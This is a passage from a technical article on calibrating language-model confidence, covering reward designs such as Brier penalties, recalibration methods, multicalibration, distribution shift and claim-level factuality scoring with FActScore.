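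These figures probably overstate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions, because contributors could only submit questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 questions a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right. If an examiner keeps only the 100 failures, the confidence is still 0.9 but the accuracy is zero. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they are likely to share some of the older models' errors. Some reference answers may also be wrong, including about 30 percent of those for the text-only chemistry and biology questions, as the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and so appears overconfident.

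Selection can't explain a failure to rank answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models, some of them newer, on the narrow task of guessing authors' ages from their writing. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.12) with correctness over 324 answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o the correlation was negative, so their stated confidence was higher on average when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's averaged 88 percent and rarely moved far from that. Stated confidence predicted which model had given the answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A fitted rule could reverse the order for the three models with negative correlations, but there is no reason to expect the reversal to hold for other tasks.

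### Making the true probability the best report

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence $q$ the model states, so the model loses no reward by stating 100 percent confidence in a guess.

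Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for an incorrect one,

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and $-0.81$ if it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probability that the answer is right, $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

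The penalty would not work alone. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average even if it reported 0.6, but it could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Under the full reward, the honest attempt earns 0.36 and the deliberate error still earns nothing. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, the honest attempt would earn $0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$, less than the deliberate error. Even if correctness had more weight, the deliberate error would still earn more on harder questions, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

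Once a model has written an answer, it is either right or wrong, so $p$ has to be a frequency over questions that the model can't tell apart. If the model is right on 60 of 100 such questions, 0.6 is the best report for each of them. The reward enforces this only for the questions used in training, so experiments have to test whether it holds for others.

### What the Brier penalty achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The table compares these confidence scores with others, on HotpotQA and on six other sets of trivia, science, maths and common-sense questions.

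| Training reward and source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model), stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness, linear classifier on activations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
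| Correctness, second language model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1 percent with it and 63.0 percent without. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37 each, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with 63 percent accuracy would get the same scores by always stating 100 percent confidence.

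On HotpotQA, the new model's Brier score was 0.21, down from 0.37. A constant forecast of 62 percent would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. The answer's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better, and fitting them to observed errors might have been enough on this dataset. The other six datasets give stronger evidence for the method, which had the best ranking and the lowest calibration error there. That error was still large, at 0.21, and the model often gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1 on these datasets.

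The results for maths were more mixed. After training on 15,000 maths problems, the model had the same calibration error as the separate classifier, 0.10, but a lower AUROC, 0.67 against 0.78. Training it first on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis raised its AUROC to 0.78. This version was also better calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy on them fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent.

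Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the uncertainty analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewarding agreement instead of a number

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that a model's stated confidence depends on wording. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the Brier penalty and found that responses giving the same answer often came with different confidences. Their method doesn't use a stated confidence, and instead trains the model so that its correct answers agree with each other and its incorrect answers don't.

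For each question the model writes eight answers. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $a_j$ be the share of the other seven answers that have the same meaning. The answer's reward is

$$Q_j + \lambda\bigl[\,Q_j a_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - a_j)\bigr],$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose five answers give the correct year 1932, two give 1933 and one gives 1930. The term in brackets is 4/7 for each correct answer, 6/7 for each 1933 and 1 for 1930, so on its own it would favour the errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 1.57, 0.86 and 1. When Yu and colleagues trained with the bracketed term alone, accuracy fell to about 3 percent.

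Unlike the Brier penalty, this reward doesn't make calibration optimal. If answer A is right on 60 percent of a group of similar questions and answer B on 40 percent, a reward for correct answers alone favours always answering A. The bracketed term has the same expected value as that reward, so it also favours perfect agreement on an answer that is right only 60 percent of the time. Experiments may therefore show a gain in calibration, but the reward doesn't guarantee one.

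The gains were substantial. Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without supporting paragraphs, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open). The table gives the average ECE and AUROC over all four sets.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.74 |
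| Correctness reward | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.75 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.68 |
| Correctness and agreement | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.80 |

The result for the Brier penalty isn't fully comparable with the other rows. The model trained with that penalty gave one answer and one number per question. The other rows use 16 answers per question, and for AUROC a question counted as correct if at least half of them were right. The confidence in those rows is $e^{-\text{SE}}$, where SE is the semantic entropy. This confidence lies between 0 and 1 but isn't the share of any answer. If ten answers split six, three and one, it is 0.41, although the most common answer's share is 0.6.

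A further test suggests that much of the miscalibration can be corrected without retraining the language model. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to the similarities among each model's sampled answers. With that classifier, the original Llama model had a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.031 after agreement training. The training still improved AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.82 for Qwen, so its more lasting benefit may be in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

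### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A model can be well calibrated on familiar questions because it has learned which topics it is bad at, or because it has learned some more general sign of error. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made their predictions before answering and without written reasoning. The researchers then tested them on topics that the training questions did not cover.

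Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04. After training, a linear classifier on the activations of the retrained network reached 0.73. (Part of this gain may come from replacing a stated number with a classifier.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the concentration of the model's answers,

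$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has a concentration of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is one of the wrong ones.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, they correlated at 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following concentration more closely on science and medical questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions followed accuracy less and concentration more as the questions became less similar to the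 training data.

Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any question, though it needs examples to learn where its settled answers are wrong. An outside observer could learn that from the same examples. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of subject. Arithmetic errors may be unusually predictable, for instance because they become more common with larger numbers, and this could also help the models track accuracy there.

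On many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B almost always chose the same wrong option, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent on any medical question. This is expected if the prediction is based on how strongly the model favours one option. The model's accuracy is 25 percent when it spreads its probability evenly over four options, and it is usually right when it strongly favours one. As with unanimous answers, the prediction can be calibrated over all strongly favoured options without showing which of them are wrong.

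### From multiple choice to free text

On a multiple-choice test, the options are fixed, so researchers can compute accuracy and concentration exactly from a few probabilities. In free text, they have to estimate both from samples, after deciding which answers mean the same thing and which are correct. And when a question has several right answers, a model can be accurate without concentrating its probability on one of them.

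Older experiments by Kadavath and colleagues show a similar pattern for short answers. Their classifier was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often badly calibrated on other tasks. They did not test whether its predictions followed concentration on those tasks, so the explanation from multiple-choice questions is plausible but unproven for free text.

Reasoning could make the model's estimate better or worse. The models of Yax and colleagues had to predict their accuracy before answering, so they had no chance to notice a mistake in a finished answer. Damani and colleagues' model examined its answer before stating a confidence, and it ranked answers better than the separate classifiers on unfamiliar question sets. But a check by the same model may rely on the same false belief that produced the error. Neither experiment covered a page of text, where the model would have to give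 each claim its own percentage or use one percentage for many claims.

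## Fitting scores to observed error rates

Token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence are all scores, and a procedure that statisticians call recalibration can turn any of them into a probability. A developer collects outputs of the kind users will see, labels each one correct or incorrect, and fits a rule that maps scores to observed accuracy. The developer then tests the rule on labelled outputs that were not used in the fit. Recalibration leaves the language model and its answers unchanged.

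Testing on separate data matters because a flexible enough rule can match any set of labels. A rule with one bin for every output would give 1 to each correct output and 0 to each incorrect one, but it wouldn't help predict whether a new output is correct. If the model answered each question several times, all the answers to a question should be in either the fitting data or the test data, not split between them, because they tend to share mistakes.

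### Four ways to fit the map

Let $s$ be an output's score, between 0 and 1, $y$ its label and $\hat{q}$ the fitted probability. Histogram binning sorts the labelled outputs into bins by score and gives every output in bin $B_m$ the accuracy of that bin:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{|B_m|} \sum_{i \in B_m} y_i$$

Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. Among functions that never fall as the score rises, it finds the $f$ that minimises $\sum_i (f(s_i) - y_i)^2$. The usual algorithm goes through the outputs in order of score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scored group is less accurate. If four groups of equal size have accuracies of 50, 65, 55 and 80 percent, it merges the middle two into one group at 60 percent.

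Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters,

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(az + b), \qquad z = \log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

with the same function $\sigma$ as in the classifiers on activations. The developer picks the $a$ and $b$ that give the observed labels the highest probability.

Temperature scaling is for models that choose among options. It divides the raw score $z_k$ of every option by the same number $T$:

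$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but $T$ is chosen to fit the labels. For a single score, it is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

In the opening example of twenty outputs, seven of the ten scored 0.9 were correct, as were six of the ten scored 0.6. Binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling all change 0.9 to 0.7 and leave 0.6 alone. Platt scaling also gives a new output with a score of 0.8 a probability of 0.66. Temperature scaling, at the best temperature of about 2.4, changes 0.9 to 0.71 and 0.6 to 0.54. It can't match both accuracies because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

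### Effects on ranking and calibration

A map that always rises with the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* Platt scaling has this property when $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores. Binning can also create ties, and it reverses the order of two bins if the higher-scored one is less accurate. Coarse bins are a particular problem for long outputs, where a reader wants to know which of many claims to check.

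Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first on a question, but it can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that its effect on a confidence depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, and another has nine, one at 0.92 and eight at 0.01. With $T = 2$, the top answers end up at 0.75 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

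Temperature scaling works well for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for binning and 5.0 percent for isotonic regression. It seems to work poorly for language models. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it generally ineffective, while the other three methods had calibration errors within 0.03 of each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that Platt scaling was consistently the best of the four. A likely reason for the difference is that the image networks were all overconfident in much the same way, so adjusting one number could fix them. A language model that writes "50 percent" may be right 30 percent of the time, and temperature scaling can't correct this because it leaves 50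 percent unchanged.

Recalibration can also do harm. Histogram binning raised the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' old five-layer network from 4.9 to 6.5 percent.

### How many labels it takes

If a bin holds $n$ independent labelled outputs with accuracy $p$, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a bin of 100 outputs with an accuracy of 80 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is $1.96 \times 0.04 = 0.078$, or about 8 points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,500 labels in that bin, or about 15,000 for ten such bins.

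The formula is an approximation, and Dobriban cites evidence that intervals of this kind can be inaccurate with 100 cases or fewer. For instance, if all 100 outputs in a bin are correct, the formula gives a margin of zero. Yet a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get all 100 right about 5 percent of the time.

Repeated answers to the same question also add less information than the same number of answers to different questions. Suppose the 100 outputs are five answers to each of 20 questions, and the five are always right or wrong together. The margin of error is then about 18 points, the same as for 20 outputs.

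Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it estimates just two numbers from all the outputs, but it assumes that the curve has a particular shape. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) argues that it is also impossible to measure how well calibrated the result is. Nearly every output gets its own probability, so any test has to group different values together, and errors within a group can cancel. Binning produces only a few values, so its error can be measured, but it needs more data. The paper proposes fitting a smooth curve and then averaging its values within bins. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this gave a fifth of the calibration error of ordinary binning with 100 bins.

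Isotonic regression needs the most care with small samples because it has no minimum group size. If the three outputs with the highest scores happen to be correct, the method gives a probability of 1 to every later output that scores as high.

### The group behind the number

Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80 percent of the time. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.8, which makes the model perfectly calibrated and improves its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. But every answer still gets the same confidence, even though anyone who could recognise the questions where the model confuses the two units could predict every error.

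They split the Brier score of a recalibrated score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = N + I + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{q}(s) - q(s))^2\bigr]$$

$N$ is the variation that remains with all the available information about the question and the answer. $I$ is the variation in accuracy among outputs that have the same score. The last term compares the fitted probability $\hat{q}(s)$ with $q(s)$, the true accuracy of outputs with score $s$. Recalibration can reduce only this term. In the example, the remaining 0.16 is all $I$.

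The same thing happens with less extreme differences. Suppose a test set has 50 biographies of famous people, which a model gets right 95 percent of the time, and 50 of obscure people, which it gets right 65 percent of the time. If all 100 have the same score, recalibration gives each a probability of 0.80. That probability is calibrated, because about 80 of the 100 will be correct, but it is 0.15 too low for the famous people and 0.15 too high for the obscure ones. The expected Brier score is 0.16. Using 0.95 and 0.65 instead would give 0.1375, and the difference of 0.0225 is $I$.

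*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English. A test set of mostly English questions could easily hide the worse calibration in other languages.

### The probability of a single text

Splitting the biographies into two groups helps, but it doesn't settle which group to use for a particular text. Suppose the model is asked to write the biography of a little-known Olympic rower. It gets 65 percent of biographies right for obscure people and 90 percent for Olympic athletes, but nobody has labelled any biographies of obscure athletes. Both figures are real frequencies, and the new biography belongs to both groups.

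Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain why narrowing the group doesn't solve it. Dawid's doubt about finding days identical to a given Tuesday applies here too. Every group large enough to yield a frequency includes cases that differ from the new one, and there are many ways to choose which differences to ignore.

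One response is that a probability is a frequency and describes only the group. On this reading, 65 percent is the share of correct texts in the group the rower's biography comes from, and it doesn't describe the biography itself. The biography is already written and either meets the correctness rule or doesn't, so its own probability of being correct may be 0 or 1, as Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*.

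Another response is to read the probability as a degree of belief. Someone who knows only that the rower is obscure can reasonably be 65 percent confident in the biography and would bet on it at even odds. This probability applies to the single text, but only for a person with that information. Someone who also knows about the Olympics has reason to be more confident, and someone who has checked every date no longer needs an estimate.

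The reference class problem remains when the probability is read as a degree of belief, because someone still has to decide which facts should determine the number. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that some version of the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about predictions for individuals.

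A probability attached to one text should therefore be reported with the group of texts it was calculated from. For example, others can check the claim that 65 percent of a model's biographies of little-known people had no factual error. Saying that one of those biographies is 65 percent likely to be correct is a fair summary for a reader who has no other relevant information, but it may be a poor guide for an editor who knows the subject.

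### Calibration in many groups at once

If no single group is the right one, a developer can try to make the probability hold in many groups. A score $f$ is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if, for every group $g$ in the collection and every value $p$ that occurs in it,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid f = p,\ \text{output in } g) = p.$$

The groups may overlap, so fitting a separate map for each doesn't work. For example, raising the confidence for all athletes also raises it for obscure athletes, which can make the confidence for obscure people as a whole less accurate. The standard algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest size-weighted error, shifts the confidence there to match the observed accuracy, and repeats. Each large enough correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

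Detommaso and colleagues applied this to language models. Questions don't come sorted into groups, so the researchers grouped them by either clustering similar prompts or asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is about mathematics. Their starting score was the "True" probability that Kadavath and colleagues had used. The table shows Brier scores on three of their six question sets, averaged over four models, with groups from clustering.

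| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.305 | 0.280 | 0.476 |
| One Platt-style map for all outputs | 0.228 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
| Standard multicalibration | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.305 |
| Revised multicalibration | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.202 |

The standard algorithm did worse than a single map because it fitted noise in small groups. The revised version corrects larger sets of outputs at a time and stops when its Brier score on separate data no longer improves. It did best in these three columns, but most of the improvement over the original score came from ordinary recalibration, which doesn't use groups.

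Results by subject were similar. Detommaso and colleagues measured the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each of MMLU's 16 broad subject areas, and the revised algorithm had the smallest in ten. In law, it reduced the average squared gap from 0.126 to 0.009, but the single map reached 0.010. In computer science, it left an average squared gap of 0.025, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points.

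Using more information about each answer may improve the probabilities more than finding a better way to convert scores into probabilities. Dey and colleagues trained predictors of correctness on a model's internal activations as well as its answer probabilities. They compared each predictor with a version whose predictions had to be a rising function of the original score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the unrestricted predictor had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower for all four models tested.

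Multicalibration needs many labels. With 20 groups and ten confidence levels there are 200 combinations, and 100 labels in each would still leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 80 percent accuracy. If every output belongs to four groups, getting 100 labels per combination takes at least 5,000 labelled outputs. The developer must also be able to tell which groups a new output belongs to. Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection, so errors on obscure rowers can remain if nobody included those rowers as a group.

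Roth and Tolbert show how to find some of the missing groups. Suppose one scoring rule uses fame and another uses profession, and the fame-based rule gives clearly higher probabilities to some set of texts. The rules can't both be right about the set's average accuracy, so labels from the set will show that at least one of them is wrong. Correcting that rule lowers its Brier score, and repeating the process leads the two rules to give similar probabilities to almost all texts.

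They estimate that about 34,000 labelled cases would make two fairly good rules agree to within 5 points on 95 percent of cases. They call this number reasonable for large-scale prediction, and it probably is for hospital records. But checking that many biographies at a quarter of an hour each would take 8,500 hours, and the number needed could be larger because the estimate leaves out a constant factor. Agreement is also a limited goal, because two rules that both give every biography 0.80 agree perfectly without distinguishing famous people from obscure ones.

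### When the outputs change

All these methods, and those that offer statistical guarantees for selected outputs, assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones. Rudner and Toner warn that calibration may not hold if the data change, and that such changes, known as distribution shift, are hard to foresee or detect.

The simplest change is in the mix of requests. If 90 percent of users ask about obscure people instead of 50 percent, overall accuracy falls from 80 to 68 percent, even though the model's accuracy on each group is unchanged. The developer can correct for this without new labels by giving requests about obscure people more weight in the fit. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), such reweighting requires that accuracy stay the same for outputs with the same features and that the old data include every kind of case found in the new data. For example, reweighting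 can't help with requests about fictional characters if the labelled set has none.

A different correction applies when overall accuracy changes but the distribution of scores stays the same among correct outputs and among incorrect outputs. The odds of being correct then change by the same factor at every score. If overall accuracy falls from 80 to 50 percent, the overall odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the correction divides all the fitted odds by four. A probability of 0.80 becomes 0.50, and 0.95 becomes 0.83. Using this correction when only the mix of topics has changed could make the probabilities worse.

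The error rate that corresponds to a given score can also change with the topic or language. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested methods that learn to predict how often a model's answers agree. Across languages, the best version had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Another version, which predicted agreement from token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the researchers moved it from one set of maths problems to another.

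Dey and colleagues tried to adapt the map without labels from the new cases. They trained a classifier to predict correctness on old, labelled prompts, ran it on new, unlabelled ones, and fitted an isotonic map to its predictions. In tests with two small models, where the new prompts differed from the old in difficulty, task or subject, this lowered the Brier score by 5 to 16 percent compared with a map fitted to the old labels. The method depends on the classifier's errors averaging out among outputs with the same score. If the classifier overestimates the probability of correctness by 8 percentage points throughout, the map will too.

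The method worked less well when the same problems were presented differently. Dey and colleagues renamed the things in a set of inventory problems, reordered the facts or added irrelevant details. A map fitted to labels did better than one fitted to the classifier's predictions in four of six comparisons, and the other two were inconclusive.

A tiny change in the map can matter if a system acts on a threshold. On harder maths problems, refitting lowered the highest score of the model Qwen2.5 3B from 0.900015 to 0.899516. A rule that accepts answers scored 0.9 or higher accepted 73 percent of the answers before the refit and none afterwards.

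The fit has to be redone for each new model. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, length-normalised token probabilities on the same trivia questions had a calibration error of 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5 7B. An update to a commercial model could change the calibration error by a similar amount without the user knowing. Labelling 100 new outputs is a useful check only for large changes. It would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 80 to 65 percent, but would probably miss a fall to 75 percent.

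### Later turns of a conversation

The cases can also change within a single conversation, because the user's reply becomes part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same three models and all three of their question sets. After the model's first answer, they sent persuasive replies, each chosen at random from a set, until the model changed its answer. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each answer was correct, then computed the expected calibration error separately for each turn. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

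| Confidence score | First answer | After one challenge | All turns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised token probability | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Classifier fitted to all turns together | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Classifier fitted to each turn | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The raw token probabilities were well calibrated on first answers but badly overconfident after one challenge. Calibration error rose by 10.1 points for Llama, 9.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with their own. Rising confidence was also an unreliable sign of improvement, since in 23.7 percent of the conversations where Llama became more confident, it had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

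Both classifiers read the model's activations, but one was trained to match accuracy over all turns together and the other to match accuracy within each turn. The classifier fitted to all turns has an overall error of 0.08, but its error after the first challenge is 0.21. Zhang and colleagues also trained the turn-by-turn classifier on trivia conversations and tested it on the other two question sets. Its calibration was only slightly worse than when it was trained on those sets.

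These results come from short factual answers and fairly small models. Each conversation ended once the model changed its answer, so the later turns include only conversations in which it had not yet done so. The persuasive messages also challenged answers whether they were right or wrong. Real users may object more often when an answer is wrong. If so, a changed answer would be correct more often than in the experiment, and a map fitted to these conversations would underestimate its probability of being correct.

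## Combining the claims of a long text

Recalibration can give a short answer a probability of being correct. But a biography may contain thirty or more statements, and a single probability for all of them doesn't show which ones to doubt. Researchers therefore split long texts into claims, estimate a probability for each, and combine these probabilities if they need one for the whole text.

### From a text to scored claims

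Panov (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the scoring with a model's answer about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes. The answer says that she won the prize in Chemistry in 1910 and in Physics in 1903. A program extracts these two claims, finds the tokens that express each one, scores the tokens, and combines the token scores into a confidence of 0.18 for the Chemistry claim and 0.82 for the Physics claim. (The Chemistry prize was in 1911.)

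A full pipeline has two more steps. The program must restore each claim's context, so that "she won it in 1903" becomes a sentence that makes sense on its own. Someone must also label a sample of claims as correct or incorrect by checking them against evidence, because the developer needs those labels to fit the scores to observed errors.

Token probabilities need some care here, since a token in a long text can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the truth. In another of Panov's examples, a model writes that someone died in a plane crash in 1928. The model gave "1928" a probability of 36.5 percent and five other years a total of 29.1 percent. It also gave 8 percent to "Norway", which would have stated where he died instead of when. Claim-conditioned probability, which Ekaterina Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, ignores alternatives that would begin a different claim:

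$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of tokens with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of tokens with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

For the year, this gives $36.5/(36.5 + 29.1) = 0.56$. A claim's score is the product of the values for all its tokens. Like other token scores, it still has to be fitted to observed errors.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced an early and widely used version of the pipeline. It doesn't estimate confidence. It measures the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports:

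$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where $A_y$ is the set of claims in text $y$ and $C$ is the source. The definition assumes that support is beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions.

InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI generated biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected lists of claims that a language model had extracted from the biographies, and a second group checked the claims. They found support for 42 percent of InstructGPT's claims, 58 percent of ChatGPT's and 71 percent of PerplexityAI's. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims each, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Its share of supported claims fell from 80 percent for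 the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure.

Checking one biography by hand cost about 4 dollars, so Min and colleagues automated the process. Their best automatic checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each of the three systems. The score is an average, so opposite mistakes cancel. If 60 of 100 claims are true, a checker that rejects 15 true claims and accepts 15 false ones still gives a score of 60 percent, although 30 of its labels are wrong. ChatGPT labeled individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its average was often further off. The individual labels matter more than the average for fitting claim probabilities.

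Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared automatic labels with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims. FActScore's labels matched the verdict on 70 percent of the claims, compared with 84 percent for a method that uses Google searches and 89 percent for one that tries Wikipedia first and then Google. FActScore did worst largely because it consults a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about one of the film's actors doesn't mention it.

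### Errors from splitting

Different programs split the same text into different numbers of claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. The sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can count as one claim or as three, about the medal, the event and the year. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being correct and errors are independent, a text with 20 claims has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors, and one with 33 claims has an 18 percent chance. Probabilities fitted with one splitting method therefore shouldn't be used with another.

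Splitting also changes the measured accuracy. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" is one false claim. Split into "she won a Nobel Prize", "she won it in Chemistry" and "she won it in 1910", it is two thirds correct. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns that trivial claims can easily inflate a text's score in this way. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that compound statements often passed when the evidence supported only part of them.

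Lost context is harder to notice. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, and its vagueness became clear only during fact-checking. Evidence about Smith's views on banking could wrongly confirm it.

A good splitter can avoid most serious errors. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers about veterinary medicine, found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages. The splitter did not invent or omit any claims, and correcting the problems changed the affected passages' scores by only 0.07 on average.

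### Errors from checking

Checking seems to be the weaker step. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing checkers that search for evidence. On two datasets, they accepted between 36 and 66 percent of the unsupported claims. The paper's own checker, trained to decide when to search, still accepted 36 percent on one dataset and 42 percent on the other.

Such errors have a large effect on the estimate for a whole text. Suppose 10 percent of a model's claims are false, and a checker accepts half of these along with all the true ones. A developer who trusts the checker will give the claims an average probability of 95 percent instead of 90 percent. For a text of twenty independent claims, the estimated chance of no errors is then 36 percent, but the real chance is 12 percent.

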